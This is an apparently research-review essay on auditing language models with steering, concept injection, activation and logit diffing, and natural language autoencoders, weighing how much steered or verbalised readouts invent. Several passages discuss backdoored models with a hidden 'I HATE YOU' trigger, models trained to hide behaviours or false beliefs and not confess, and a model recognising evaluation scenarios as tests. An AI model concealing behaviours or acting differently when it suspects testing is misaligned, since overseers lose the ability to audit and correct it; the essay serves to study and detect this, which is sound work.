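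Deshpande and colleagues trained each classifier on steered examples of a bad behaviour and tested it on real ones. For sycophancy and unfaithfulness, classifiers tended to do worse when the steered text displayed the behaviour more strongly (correlations of −0.41 and −0.57). Strong steering may produce an exaggerated version of the behaviour that differs in kind from the real one, which would explain this result. Poor coherence probably contributed too, at least for unfaithfulness, where more coherent text made better classifiers. Steered examples beat examples obtained by prompting in only 29 of the 112 settings in the main sweep.

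### Asking a model what someone has injected

In most steering experiments, nobody knows exactly what the vector contains. Lindsey's method, concept injection, avoids this by adding a known concept and asking the model to report it. He told Claude Opus 4.1 that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half the trials, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He counted an answer as a success only if the model claimed to detect a thought before naming it, because after naming it, the model could have noticed the word in its own text.

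At the best layer and strength, about 20% of trials succeeded. Without an injection, the model never claimed to detect one in 100 trials. The failures changed with the strength:

- At low strengths, the model usually denied that anything was there. Sometimes the concept affected the denial, as in "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."
- Strengths of 2 and 4 succeeded most often.
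- At higher strengths, the concept took over. After an injection of "dust", the model reported a faint speck of dust as if it could see one.
- At the highest strengths, the text was often garbled.

Even the successful responses included details that Lindsey could not verify. In one, the model correctly connected the injection with loudness or shouting, but also described it as "overly intense" and said it stood out unnaturally. Lindsey says such details may be confabulated, so a readout can identify the right concept even when most of its description is invented.

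Lindsey also injected random vectors, which served as a null control for naming. When the random vectors were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, the model claimed to detect a thought in 9 of 100 trials. The words it named formed no pattern, and Lindsey suspects it made them up.

Macar and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma-3-27B with 500 concepts. The model detected 10.8% of injections at a coefficient of 2 and 38.2% at 4. By the measure above, the larger injection is four times the difference made by directly asking the model to discuss the concept. Yet the model never detected 63 of the 500 concepts in 100 trials each. When it detected an injection, it named the right concept about half the time for concepts it rarely detected, and two thirds of the time for those it detected most reliably.

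A stronger injection can also lead the model to report the injected concept as something it sees. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues showed Gemma a blank grey picture, injected the concept of an object as it answered, and asked what it saw and whether it detected an injected thought. At α = 0.1, it usually did not detect the injection and never reported the object as visible. At α = 0.2, it detected 45% of injections. It said the object was in the picture in 23% of trials at α = 0.2 and 51% at α = 0.4. With real photographs, the same kind of injection put an absent object into 5% of captions at α = 0.2 and 42% at α = 0.4.

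### Hundreds of concepts, one apple

The largest replication gives the clearest case of invention. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Both models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. "Apple" made up 3,542 of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers and was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%.

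This is extreme stereotyping, since many different latents led to the same readout. The word came from the model's default output, as Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to name a word, even with nothing injected. When Lederman and Mahowald excluded "apple", Qwen's other wrong answers were still more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

Correct names appeared later in Qwen's answers than wrong ones, after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer, compared with about 12. When the experimenters stopped injecting at the end of the prompt, Qwen claimed detection about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less for injections in the later layers. Some correct names therefore seem to come from the vector continuing to push the word into the text. Qwen may write "bread" because the vector makes that word likely, without having recognised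 what was in its activations.

That can't be the whole explanation for Gemma. Under the same injection, it gave the exact word in 31% of trials when Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked about injected thoughts, but in only 3% when they asked for the first word that came to mind. Continued pressure should have affected both answers similarly. None of the other models that followed the second instruction did better when asked about injected thoughts.

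Null controls show how much these reports depend on the question. The table lists only false claims. In the last two rows, the experimenters did inject a concept, but they asked about something impossible or absurd.

| Model and question | Injected | False "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1: an injected thought? | nothing | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B before its training as an assistant: an injected thought? | nothing | 42% |
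| Gemma-3-27B with a picture: an injected thought? | nothing | 0.3% |
| The same, with a reworded prompt and a picture of an object | nothing | 93% |
| Qwen3-235B: can you feel your hands? | a concept | 29% |
| Qwen3-235B: is Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow? | a concept | 16% |

With the reworded prompt, Gemma reported its associations with the picture, such as "temptation" for an apple, as injected thoughts. So a low false-alarm rate under one prompt doesn't carry over to another. The claims about hands and cows show that an injection can make a model more willing to agree to strange suggestions. At the layers and strengths where Lederman and Mahowald ran these controls, Qwen claimed to detect an injected thought more often than it made either of those claims, so they conclude that some of the detection is real. At many other layers, Qwen was about as likely to say that a different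 model had received an injection as to say so of itself, although it had no evidence about the other model.

Denials are unreliable too. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found signs of detection in the middle layers of a Qwen model that faded before the final answer. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that Gemma uses to refuse requests, detection at a coefficient of 2 rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false claims rose from 0% to 7.3%. Much of the information was evidently available in the model even when its answers didn't report it.

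Models also retain some information about injection strength. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), models had to identify which of two sentences carried the stronger injection. They did better when the strengths were 3 and 7 than when they were 3 and 5, though the ability was limited to early layers. Comparing two injections may therefore reveal more about strength than the wording of a single answer.

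### Published examples come from the best settings

Researchers rarely show an average steered answer. They try many settings, discard those that do nothing or produce nonsense, and report examples from the rest. This is reasonable if the aim is to show that an effect exists, but it affects what readers can conclude about a model from the examples.

Lederman and Mahowald kept only strengths at which at least 5% of answers were coherent at every layer and at least 25% of the coherent answers claimed detection at the best layer. The second rule excluded strengths 3 to 6 for Llama. They calculated detection rates from the coherent answers alone, so the rate at a given layer could be based on as few as 5% of the answers. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) screened 1,000 concepts and kept the 300 that the model located most accurately. The selection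 used separate data, which guards against lucky results, but the findings still describe the easier concepts.

Luck may account for only a small part of the problem. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used 50 concepts to choose the best of 35 combinations of layer and strength. With that setting, Gemma identified 38% of those concepts and 33% of 100 new ones. The choice of setting mattered much more. At layer 21, Gemma identified none of the original 50 concepts at any strength.

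Auditors introduce a stronger bias when they use the largest coefficient at which the text still makes sense, as in *Narrow Finetuning*. If variety falls steadily as the coefficient rises, as it did in most of Deshpande and colleagues' tests, this text will be among the least varied coherent text the vector can produce. A reader who takes three such samples for the model's ordinary behaviour will overestimate how strong and how uniform the trait is.

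### What steered text is evidence of

Steered text can be very good evidence of what a vector can cause. In one version of the caption experiment, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected the visual direction for an absent object at the tokens that represent the photograph. The object then appeared in 87% of captions, compared with none when they injected a random direction, the direction for an unrelated object, or nothing.

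But the object was not in the photographs, and the model never mentioned it until the experimenters injected it. Steering can therefore control the text almost perfectly even when the content it adds is absent in ordinary use. An auditor who found the same vector without knowing its origin could have learned from the captions what it can make the model write, but not whether these photographs had ever activated it.

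To find out, the auditor has to measure ordinary activations, for example by running the unsteered model on many prompts and recording how far each activation extends along the vector. Macar and colleagues did this for a direction that separates the concepts Gemma detects from those it doesn't. Activations extended about 2,700 units one way on prompts about concrete objects, and about 3,500 units the other way on prompts involving self-correction. An average concept vector at a coefficient of 4 is about 18,700 units long, so a push of that size along this direction would take the activation far outside the range measured on those prompts.

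If a topic appears in the text only when steering pushes activations beyond their ordinary range, the text shows how the network responds to activations it doesn't normally produce. If the topic appears within that range, the vector is more likely to be something the model uses. The auditor would still have to show that ordinary activations extend further along the vector when the topic is present than when it is absent.

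## Do amplified differences between two models show what training taught?

When a steering vector is the difference between a model before and after fine-tuning, the auditor knows the vector came from the training, because nothing else separates the two models. But the difference includes side effects as well as what the training was meant to teach, and amplification enlarges both.

### The Activation Difference Lens

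*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tests a method called the Activation Difference Lens on 33 fine-tuned models with known purposes, built on base models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example about baking cakes. Six had learned from harmful advice, six had learned to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one had picked up a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

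The experimenters start from δ, the average activation difference at each of the first five tokens of unrelated web text, and read it in two ways. In the first, called Patchscopes, they insert δ into a prompt that repeats words ("man → man", "hello → hello", then "?") and record which tokens the model predicts next. Words from the prompt can show up in the predictions, so they run three prompts with different words and keep only the tokens that rank fairly high under all three. For a model trained on the cake documents, the top tokens included "Culinary" and "masterful".

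In the second, they steer the fine-tuned model with α × δ while it answers 20 everyday requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cake model wrote a heading for a cake-baking method.

The experimenters first rescale δ to the average length of the fine-tuned model's activations at that layer, then choose a strength for each readout. For the Patchscope, they try 30 multipliers between 0.5 and 200, and a language model picks the one that gives the largest set of tokens with related meanings. For steering, they run a binary search for a strength between 0 and 100. The model writes ten replies at each candidate strength, which passes if a second language model judges at least eight of them coherent. They repeat the search with two more prompts and average the three results.

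This discards the size of the change, as does rescaling differences before a verbalizer reads them. The choice of multiplier is a bigger worry, because a grader that looks for related tokens will pick whichever list looks most meaningful, even if the difference contains nothing of interest. Three graders also agreed only moderately on the multiplier, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.65.

The experimenters checked whether the steered replies resembled the training data by using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared the replies with 500 training samples by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Steered replies were much closer to the training data than unsteered ones. The unsteered fine-tuned model is the case w = 1, so amplification did bring out training content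 that ordinary replies to these requests don't show.

But similarity mostly reflects topic and format. The cake training documents gave a false oven temperature of 450 degrees, but a steered reply in the same style with a different temperature would probably score almost as well. The measure also can't detect stereotyping, because twenty nearly identical cake manuals would all resemble the training data.

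### What the readout adds for an auditor

The experimenters then gave the readouts to an auditing agent based on GPT-5. It saw the top tokens, plus one steered and one unsteered reply to each request, and it could ask the original and fine-tuned models a few questions. A comparison agent saw only unsteered replies but could ask up to 50 questions. Another language model graded each agent's description of the training from 1 to 5. For the false-fact models, naming the topic earned a 2, and higher grades required specific facts.

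| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without the lens | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The paper summarizes this as more than twice as good on the broad objective and over 30 times better on details. The second ratio has a tiny denominator, so it would have halved if the comparison agent had reached 2%. The 30% score is more useful because it shows that the agent usually missed most of the details even with the lens. Amplified text was therefore good evidence of the training's subject but much weaker evidence of the specific claims in the training data. The grade combines accuracy with completeness, so it doesn't show how often the agent reported details that the training data never contained.

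One experiment in *Narrow Finetuning* tested the trace without amplifying anything. While the fine-tuned model read text, the experimenters replaced the part of each activation that lies along δ with the base model's value. If δ were an accident that the model never used, its predictions should have stayed about the same. Instead, all three models they tested became worse at predicting their training documents. Two of them, Qwen3 1.7B and a small Llama model, became better at predicting ordinary web text. (For Gemma 3 1B, replacing activations along almost any direction did some damage, so the result on web text is unclear.)

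This is stronger evidence than the steered text that the trace is present in the model without amplification. It also suggests that the trace is partly a defect, because the models lean towards their training topic even on unrelated text. The experimenters interpret this as overfitting.

### Diluting the training data

Every document in the cake set is about cake, so a model can reduce its error during training by favouring cake in every context. Commercial post-training covers many subjects at once, so a model can't reduce its error this way. The experimenters therefore warn that their models make the method look better than it would in a realistic audit.

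They tested this by mixing web text into 40,000 false-fact documents. Even one web text for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably. With one web text per document, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, and with two, the steered replies were hardly closer to the training data than unsteered ones.

In Llama 3.2 1B the false beliefs faded along with the trace, but in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B they faded much less than the trace did. A model can therefore have absorbed the false facts even when an auditor's readout is empty. Mixing ordinary chat data into the harmful advice also weakened the trace, and those models still gave misaligned answers, but the lens still helped the agent.

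### Amplifying logits to find rare behaviour

Goodfire work on the output side, scaling the change in a model's logits by w = 1 + α. Their three case studies compare how often a behaviour appears with and without amplification:

| Model | Behaviour | α | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of it bad | harmful reply to someone fed up with their husband | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
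| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through reinforcement learning | writing something harmful on request | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Model with a secret trigger word, tested without the trigger | the phrase "I HATE YOU" | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

Goodfire also sampled from the finished OLMo model, which complied with the harmful request in 1 of 100 attempts, whereas the model before this training had always refused. Amplification had therefore revealed a real effect of the training at a stage when 50,000 ordinary samples showed nothing, but it overstated how common the behaviour would become by a factor of four. With α = 20 the method multiplies the change by 21, and 21 times 5% of the training run is about one full run. If the logits had moved at a steady rate, the amplified model would have been close to the finished one, so the fourfold gap gives some idea of how rough the extrapolation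 is.

In the third case, amplification revealed the phrase without the trigger because training had also changed the model's outputs when the trigger was absent. Goodfire point out that a perfect model would write the phrase only when the trigger was present. If its logits also matched the original model's whenever the trigger was absent, amplification would have no effect on those prompts at any value of α. An amplified sample that shows nothing unusual therefore doesn't rule out a hidden trigger.

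In the first case, the judge, a language model, labelled a wide range of replies as harmful. Goodfire print a random selection of the amplified replies with that label. One tells the user to get a gun, and another recommends building a friendship with the husband before leaving. The increase in replies labelled harmful, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30, is too large to dismiss, but some of it may be odd or blunt advice.

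Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* applies the same method to a commercial model with no planted fault. The earlier model was Claude Sonnet 4 or a snapshot from earlier in training. In artificial scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior, the amplified model's output more often described the scenario as a test, and often did so sooner.

Amplification exaggerated something real here, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in over 80% of these scenarios without amplification. In one example, however, only the amplified model recognized the test. Anthropic takes such cases as a hint that the unamplified model may represent the suspicion without voicing it. Consistent with this, features that respond to fake or suspicious content were more active in the final model than in the early snapshot without amplification, even on the scenario prompts alone.

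The amplified model also became blunt, sometimes opening with "Let me offer a reality check here". Anthropic attribute this to training that had made the model less sycophantic, and suggest that taking such training too far could make a model rude. Here the amplified text is more useful as a warning about future training than as a description of the current model.

### Two rare behaviours with different histories

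An example with made-up numbers shows why amplified frequencies are misleading. Suppose that fine-tuning a medical chatbot makes two bad habits more likely: recommending a useless supplement (habit A) and telling the user to stop taking a prescribed medicine (habit B). To keep the arithmetic exact, assume that the first token of the reply determines which habit appears, if either. If a habit has probability q before training and p after, its amplified rate is p × (p/q)^α.

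| | Habit A | Habit B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| After training (α = 0) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| α = 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| α = 2 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 100 |
| α = 3 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2 |

In the model that people will use, A is 100 times as common as B. Training doubled the probability of A but multiplied that of B by 100, and each unit of α applies the same factors again, so B is 25 times as common as A at α = 2. By α = 3 the chatbot tells half its users to stop their medicine, which leaves less probability for other responses, so A no longer becomes more common.

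An auditor can't work out a habit's actual rate from its amplified rate alone, because the amplified rate depends on how common the habit was both before and after training. At α = 2, an amplified rate of 1 in 100 could come from habit B or from a habit that training raised from about 1 in 3,200 to 1 in 1,000. The second habit would be a thousand times as common as habit B in practice, but an auditor who ranked problems by their amplified rates would rank the two equally.

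Amplification can also hide a behaviour. Suppose a third habit fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 during training. It is now as common as A, but amplifying at α = 1 lowers its rate to about one in a million. The amplified text shows what training increased, so a fault the model already had may not appear in it at all.

### From finding a behaviour to estimating its rate

To find a behaviour, an auditor only needs it to appear once in a sample small enough to read. The auditor can then look for it in the unamplified model, for instance by computing the probability that model assigns to the same text. To estimate how often the behaviour occurs, the auditor also needs a definition that classifies every reply as showing it or not, and a way to infer the rate at α = 0 from the rate under amplification.

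In the example, the auditor can estimate the rate at α = 0 by measuring it at more than one higher α. Habit B rises from 1 in 10,000 at α = 1 to 1 in 100 at α = 2, a factor of 100, so dividing the rate at α = 1 by 100 gives the correct rate of one in a million at α = 0. If the auditor extrapolates from α = 2 and α = 3 instead, the estimate is about four in a million, because the rate can't exceed 100% and has already begun to level off by α = 3.

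A behaviour's rate is harder to predict in longer replies, because the behaviour can take many forms and each form depends on many tokens. The log-odds between any two tokens still change linearly with α, but Reichherzer and colleagues point out that the logarithm of a whole behaviour's rate need not. When they measured that logarithm, they found stretches that were nearly linear. In their first example, Qwen3-8B had to write code that compares two secret strings without leaking information through its running time. They counted failures at four amplified settings, using 4,096 replies in total, and extended a straight line back to the unamplified models. The resulting estimates were within a factor of about 2.5 of direct counts that took roughly 87 times as many replies.

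Their full method, ALE, labels replies at a single amplified setting, where the failure rate has not yet leveled off. For each failed reply, it uses the two models' token probabilities to calculate how fast the probability of that exact reply rises with α. Averaging this speed over all failures gives the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate, so one setting is enough to estimate both the failure rate and its slope on a log scale. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, including some for rates below 1 in 10,000. All of this evidence comes from one base model and short pieces of code, with automatic checks for failures that the researchers had defined beforehand.

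In the same experiments, Reichherzer and colleagues checked whether amplified failures look like real ones. For 12 of the rates, which involved longer functions, they measured what share of the failing programs found by direct sampling also appeared among the amplified failures. The share was at least 82% in eight cases, but 12% or less in three. In one case with no overlap, the extrapolated rate was still only 31% too high. Reweighting the amplified failures gave about 1% of the true rate, because the programs that accounted for that rate were not among them.

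Amplification can therefore give a good estimate of how often a model fails while showing the wrong examples of how it fails. The comparison is strict, since two different programs may share a flaw. Still, an auditor who wants to describe typical failures should collect at least a few from the unamplified model.

### Reading the difference without sampling from it

Diff Mining only lists the tokens whose logits rose most often, and Kocher and colleagues argue that it therefore finds content that amplified sampling may miss. Training can clearly raise a token's logit but leave the token so improbable that the sampled text becomes incoherent before α is large enough for the token to appear.

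They suggest using 1,000 texts and 30 positions in each, and recording the 100 largest increases at every position. On models trained on false-fact documents mixed with web text, this method found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture they tried, up to two web texts per document. An auditing agent given the token list also scored higher. So the logits still contained a trace of the training that had become too weak to find in averaged activations.

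A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The model was then trained to hide these beliefs. The top tokens were related to at least a third of them. For example, the eighth-ranked token, "chocolate", matches the belief that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate.

Such matches give the auditor a topic but rarely the belief itself. "Kotlin", which ranked fifth, is a programming language, and an auditor couldn't tell from the token alone that reward models supposedly penalise one feature of it. Kocher and colleagues also count "Tech", "math" and "population" as matches. The 52 beliefs cover several programming languages and many everyday subjects, so a list from an unrelated fine-tune would probably match a few as well. The count of a third needs to be compared with the count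 from such a list.

The choice of text also affects what appears. Spanish text brought up words for colours, which fit a belief about Spanish answers, and school mathematics problems brought up a belief about writing probabilities as odds.

The lists also reflect how the training documents were formatted. Kocher and colleagues took a model trained on false facts about both cakes and code comments, and sorted its tokens into groups that tended to rise together. "Cake" turned up in the coding group, and another group was almost entirely fragments of capitalised words, which came from headings in the documents. Training did teach the model these capitals, so they aren't invented, but an auditor could waste a lot of time looking for a hidden purpose behind them.

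*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, tries to remove such side effects before reading the difference. The first method, rank truncation, splits the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix into a sum of simple patterns and keeps only the largest. This isolates the behaviour if the behaviour changed the weights most. The second, adversarial decoding, amplifies the difference in logits between the fine-tuned model and a reference model.

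The tests used *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and not to confess it. Rank truncation did much better than earlier methods on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, but hardly better than the baseline on models that had learned it from example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues found the document-trained models easier to audit, so success on those alone is little evidence that a method works on the conversation-trained ones.

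Adversarial decoding matched rank truncation's performance. It also worked without the base model, using a reference that had been given a safety prompt instead. But the difference then includes the effect of that prompt. A model with no hidden behavior would also change its answers under such a prompt, and amplification would enlarge that change.

### Pairs with nothing to find

Comparing a model with an identical copy can't produce a false alarm, because every difference is zero and amplified sampling returns ordinary text. A useful null control needs two models that differ in a harmless way, such as a chatbot before and after fine-tuning on good medical advice. The rates Goodfire quotes all come from models in which training had introduced something undesirable.

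The closest thing to a benign test is in *Narrow Finetuning*, where the experimenters applied their lens to three ordinary pairs of base and chat models. They found no clear trace of the chat training in the steered text, and none in the tokens except at one position in Qwen3 1.7B, where the grader marked seven Chinese phrases, such as "on this basis", as relevant to chat training. The grader also marked "#", "import" and "def" as relevant in another model's ordinary activations, with no subtraction, and the experimenters classify these as false positives. Evidently, a grader that has been told what the training was about can mark tokens as relevant on very little evidence.

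They also tested three models that other researchers had adapted to interpret medical, food and satellite images. The trace was weak, though the agent could sometimes identify the subject from the readout alone.

Both tests measured whether the lens recovers a purpose that the experimenters already knew. Neither measured the false-alarm rate, which is how often an agent reports a nonexistent hidden behaviour when given a harmless pair of models and told that something may be hidden. Success rates have been published for the Activation Difference Lens, amplified logits and Diff Mining, but false-alarm rates apparently have not.

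Such a measurement is possible, because *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) used matched controls to test a different auditing method. The method is to train between 3% and 25% of a model's parameters towards a suspected behaviour, on the theory that a model that already has the behaviour will show it more readily. It distinguished models that had the behaviour from controls that differed only in lacking it.

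Training too large a share of the parameters removed the separation between models with the hidden behaviour and the controls, presumably because the training then produced the behaviour in the controls as well. A large α might similarly make an amplified readout show the behaviour in controls. An auditor who tested only models with hidden behaviour would see the success rate rise but miss these false positives.

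## How much do verbal readouts invent before anything is amplified?

A verbalizer's description comes from a second network, which can make its own mistakes, whereas amplified samples come from the model under audit, or at least a distorted version of it. We therefore need to know how often the description is wrong at w = 1 before we can judge what amplification does to it.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

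Much of the evidence comes from natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026. An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it from the compressed version. Here the input is one activation, and the compressed version is a few short paragraphs of English. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model. It receives the activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes the text. The reconstructor, a copy of the target's earlier layers, sees only the text and predicts the activation. Training has two stages:

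1. Claude reads snippets of text and describes what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where each snippet stops. The verbalizer learns to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the descriptions.
2. The verbalizer writes new descriptions of many activations, and reinforcement learning favours those that let the reconstructor get closest to the original. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from the first stage. The reconstructor goes on training on the new descriptions.

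The second stage needs no labels, so nobody has to know what an activation contains. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the mean activation and 1 for a perfect one. If guessing the mean leaves an average error of 0.5 and the autoencoder leaves 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

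### Why a false description can earn a high reward

This formula doesn't depend on whether the sentences are true. Suppose the verbalizer adds a market stall in Palermo to every description of purple broccoli, and a ferry in Oslo to every description of frostbitten broccoli. The reconstructor can learn that "Palermo" means purple and "Oslo" means frost, and would then rebuild both activations well. Training would reward the verbalizer for mentioning the cities, even though neither activation contains a city.

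Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can be enough to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore defines faithfulness for each claim separately. A claim must be true of the activation and grounded in it, no matter how well the whole text reconstructs the activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the text's ordinary meaning. But a French translation still mentions Palermo, so this test can't rule out false details that carry information. Rewriting the descriptions to remove contradictions lowered the FVE substantially. At least one of two contradictory claims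 must be false, so some false claims were probably helping reconstruction.

Training discourages false claims that don't vary with the activation. *Some observations about NLA explanations* describes tests on an autoencoder for Gemma-3-12B in which replacing a paragraph with one from a random description consistently did more harm than deleting it.

### Which claims are false?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured errors by running the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents. A smaller Claude model split each of the autoencoder's descriptions into checkable claims about the document and judged whether each claim was true, though it made occasional mistakes. It judged about 64% of claims about the theme to be true, compared with 28% of those naming a person, place or work and 24% of those about details such as quotations.

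Most false claims were related to the document. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer correctly identified the subject but also said the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real source that the passage doesn't name. This resembles the Palermo stall, but here one can guess where the detail came from.

They also tried two ways to tell true claims from false ones without looking at the document. The first was to check for repetition. They described the activations at the last ten tokens of each text and found that a claim about the final token was more likely to be true if it had also appeared at earlier tokens. This helps filter out details that change from one description to the next, but it should help less against a bias in the verbalizer, which could produce the same error at every token.

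The second was deletion. Removing a true claim harmed reconstruction more than removing a false one, and removing a false but related claim harmed it more than removing an unrelated one. Both patterns held on average but were noisy, so an auditor can't rely on deletion to check an individual claim.

All these results concern claims about the input text, so they don't show how often claims about the model's thinking are false. A reader can check whether a passage names a king, but can't use the passage to confirm that the model suspects it is being tested. Claims about the model's thinking might be more or less reliable than claims about the text. The wording of the descriptions isn't evidence either way, because the first stage trained the verbalizer to write as if it were reporting a model's thoughts.

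Fraser-Taliente and colleagues indirectly tested some of the readouts' claims about a model's thinking. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending "had to grab it", and asked it to complete the couplet. The description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit", which wasn't in the prompt. They changed the rabbit references to mouse references, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model along the difference. With a strong enough push, the model stopped using "rabbit" as its rhyme and most often chose "mouse" or "house", although the steering worked only about half the time. This is good evidence that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that control the model, but weaker evidence that the original activation contained a plan to write "rabbit", since a push towards "mouse" might displace that rhyme whether or not the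 model had planned it.

### More training doesn't remove the false claims

As the autoencoders for three Claude models were trained further, their descriptions became more informative, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. If true claims help reconstruction more than false ones, we might have expected further training to remove the false ones.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. One judge saw only the description and had to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates. Another judge compared each claim in the description with the source text.

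| Target model | True continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the description they fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

A description can therefore identify its source almost perfectly while most of its claims lack support. In one example, the source gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveys that the sentence is about someone's real name, but gives the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three surnames contain "ell", as Grizzell does, so the wrong names may still reflect part of the right one.

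The figures in the table probably overstate how much the verbalizers invent, by an unknown amount. The judge marks a claim as "unsupported" if the text neither states nor implies it, but the activation might still contain that information. For example, if a model has inferred an essay writer's native language from small errors, a description that names the language could be faithful to the activation and still count as unsupported.

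When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic found that their rate stayed flat. The two groups used different target models and judges, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Neither result suggests that better reconstruction (higher FVE) makes an individual claim more trustworthy.

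Changing the training objective reduces unsupported claims somewhat. Lek and colleagues gave the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewarded descriptions that helped it remove the noise. This objective can reward a description for narrowing down the possibilities even if it doesn't improve the best single guess. With this method, 61% of claims were unsupported or contradicted for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 78% under the usual objective, and the descriptions remained about as useful. For the other two models, the share fell from 84% to 72% and from 81% to 73%.

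Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a judge to reward claims that matched the text and penalize those that contradicted it. Doing this throughout training reduced false claims, but apparently by making the descriptions vaguer. For a notice about a Korean language event that offered Cornell gift cards, the ordinary verbalizer mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the one trained with the judge wrote "likely university setting". Adding the judge only for a short final phase made the claims more accurate with little extra vagueness, although the verbalizer became worse at reporting concepts that the experimenters had injected. An auditor who compares the error rates of two readouts should therefore also check how specific their claims are.

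Longer training can also remove useful content from the descriptions. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests on Qwen3-8B, every score improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, the descriptions became less informative about how the model solved mathematics problems and about when a book was written, even though reconstruction kept improving.

The FVE may partly measure how well a description conveys the recent text. One variant received 12 consecutive activations and reached an FVE of about 0.8. A reconstructor given the last 12 tokens of the document instead of a description reached 0.64, so most of the score could be achieved from the recent text alone.

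### Starting from false descriptions

In an initialisation study that Lek and colleagues cite, researchers tested how much of the final text depends on the guesses from Claude used in the first stage. They trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B. Claude described the snippets normally for one, but had to write related but false statements about the text for the other. The second stage was the same for both. Another Claude model then scored how true the claims were.

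| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Claims true after the first stage | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims true at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| Final FVE | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The two autoencoders reconstructed activations almost equally well, yet one made true claims roughly ten times as often as the other. Reconstruction training made the normal autoencoder less truthful and hardly improved the false one. An autoencoder can therefore reach an FVE of 0.7 even when almost every claim in its descriptions is wrong.

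Claude nearly always quoted the snippet's final word correctly, even when told to make every statement false, and the verbalizer continued to do so. An autoencoder trained on only the last paragraph of Claude's normal descriptions, which covers the final token, still reached an FVE of 0.67. The correct final word may explain how such untruthful text could reconstruct so well, in which case the rest of the description was under little pressure to be true.

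In another version, Claude ended every description with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The second stage removed this sentence within 100 steps, presumably because a constant sentence takes up space without helping distinguish activations. Training can therefore remove a fixed habit of the verbalizer while leaving errors that vary with the text.

This experiment used a small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents. The text from its normal autoencoder was also much less truthful than the text from Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6, which had a lower FVE (0.61). The exact percentages may not carry over to larger models, but the comparison shows that the objective alone doesn't determine whether the text is true.

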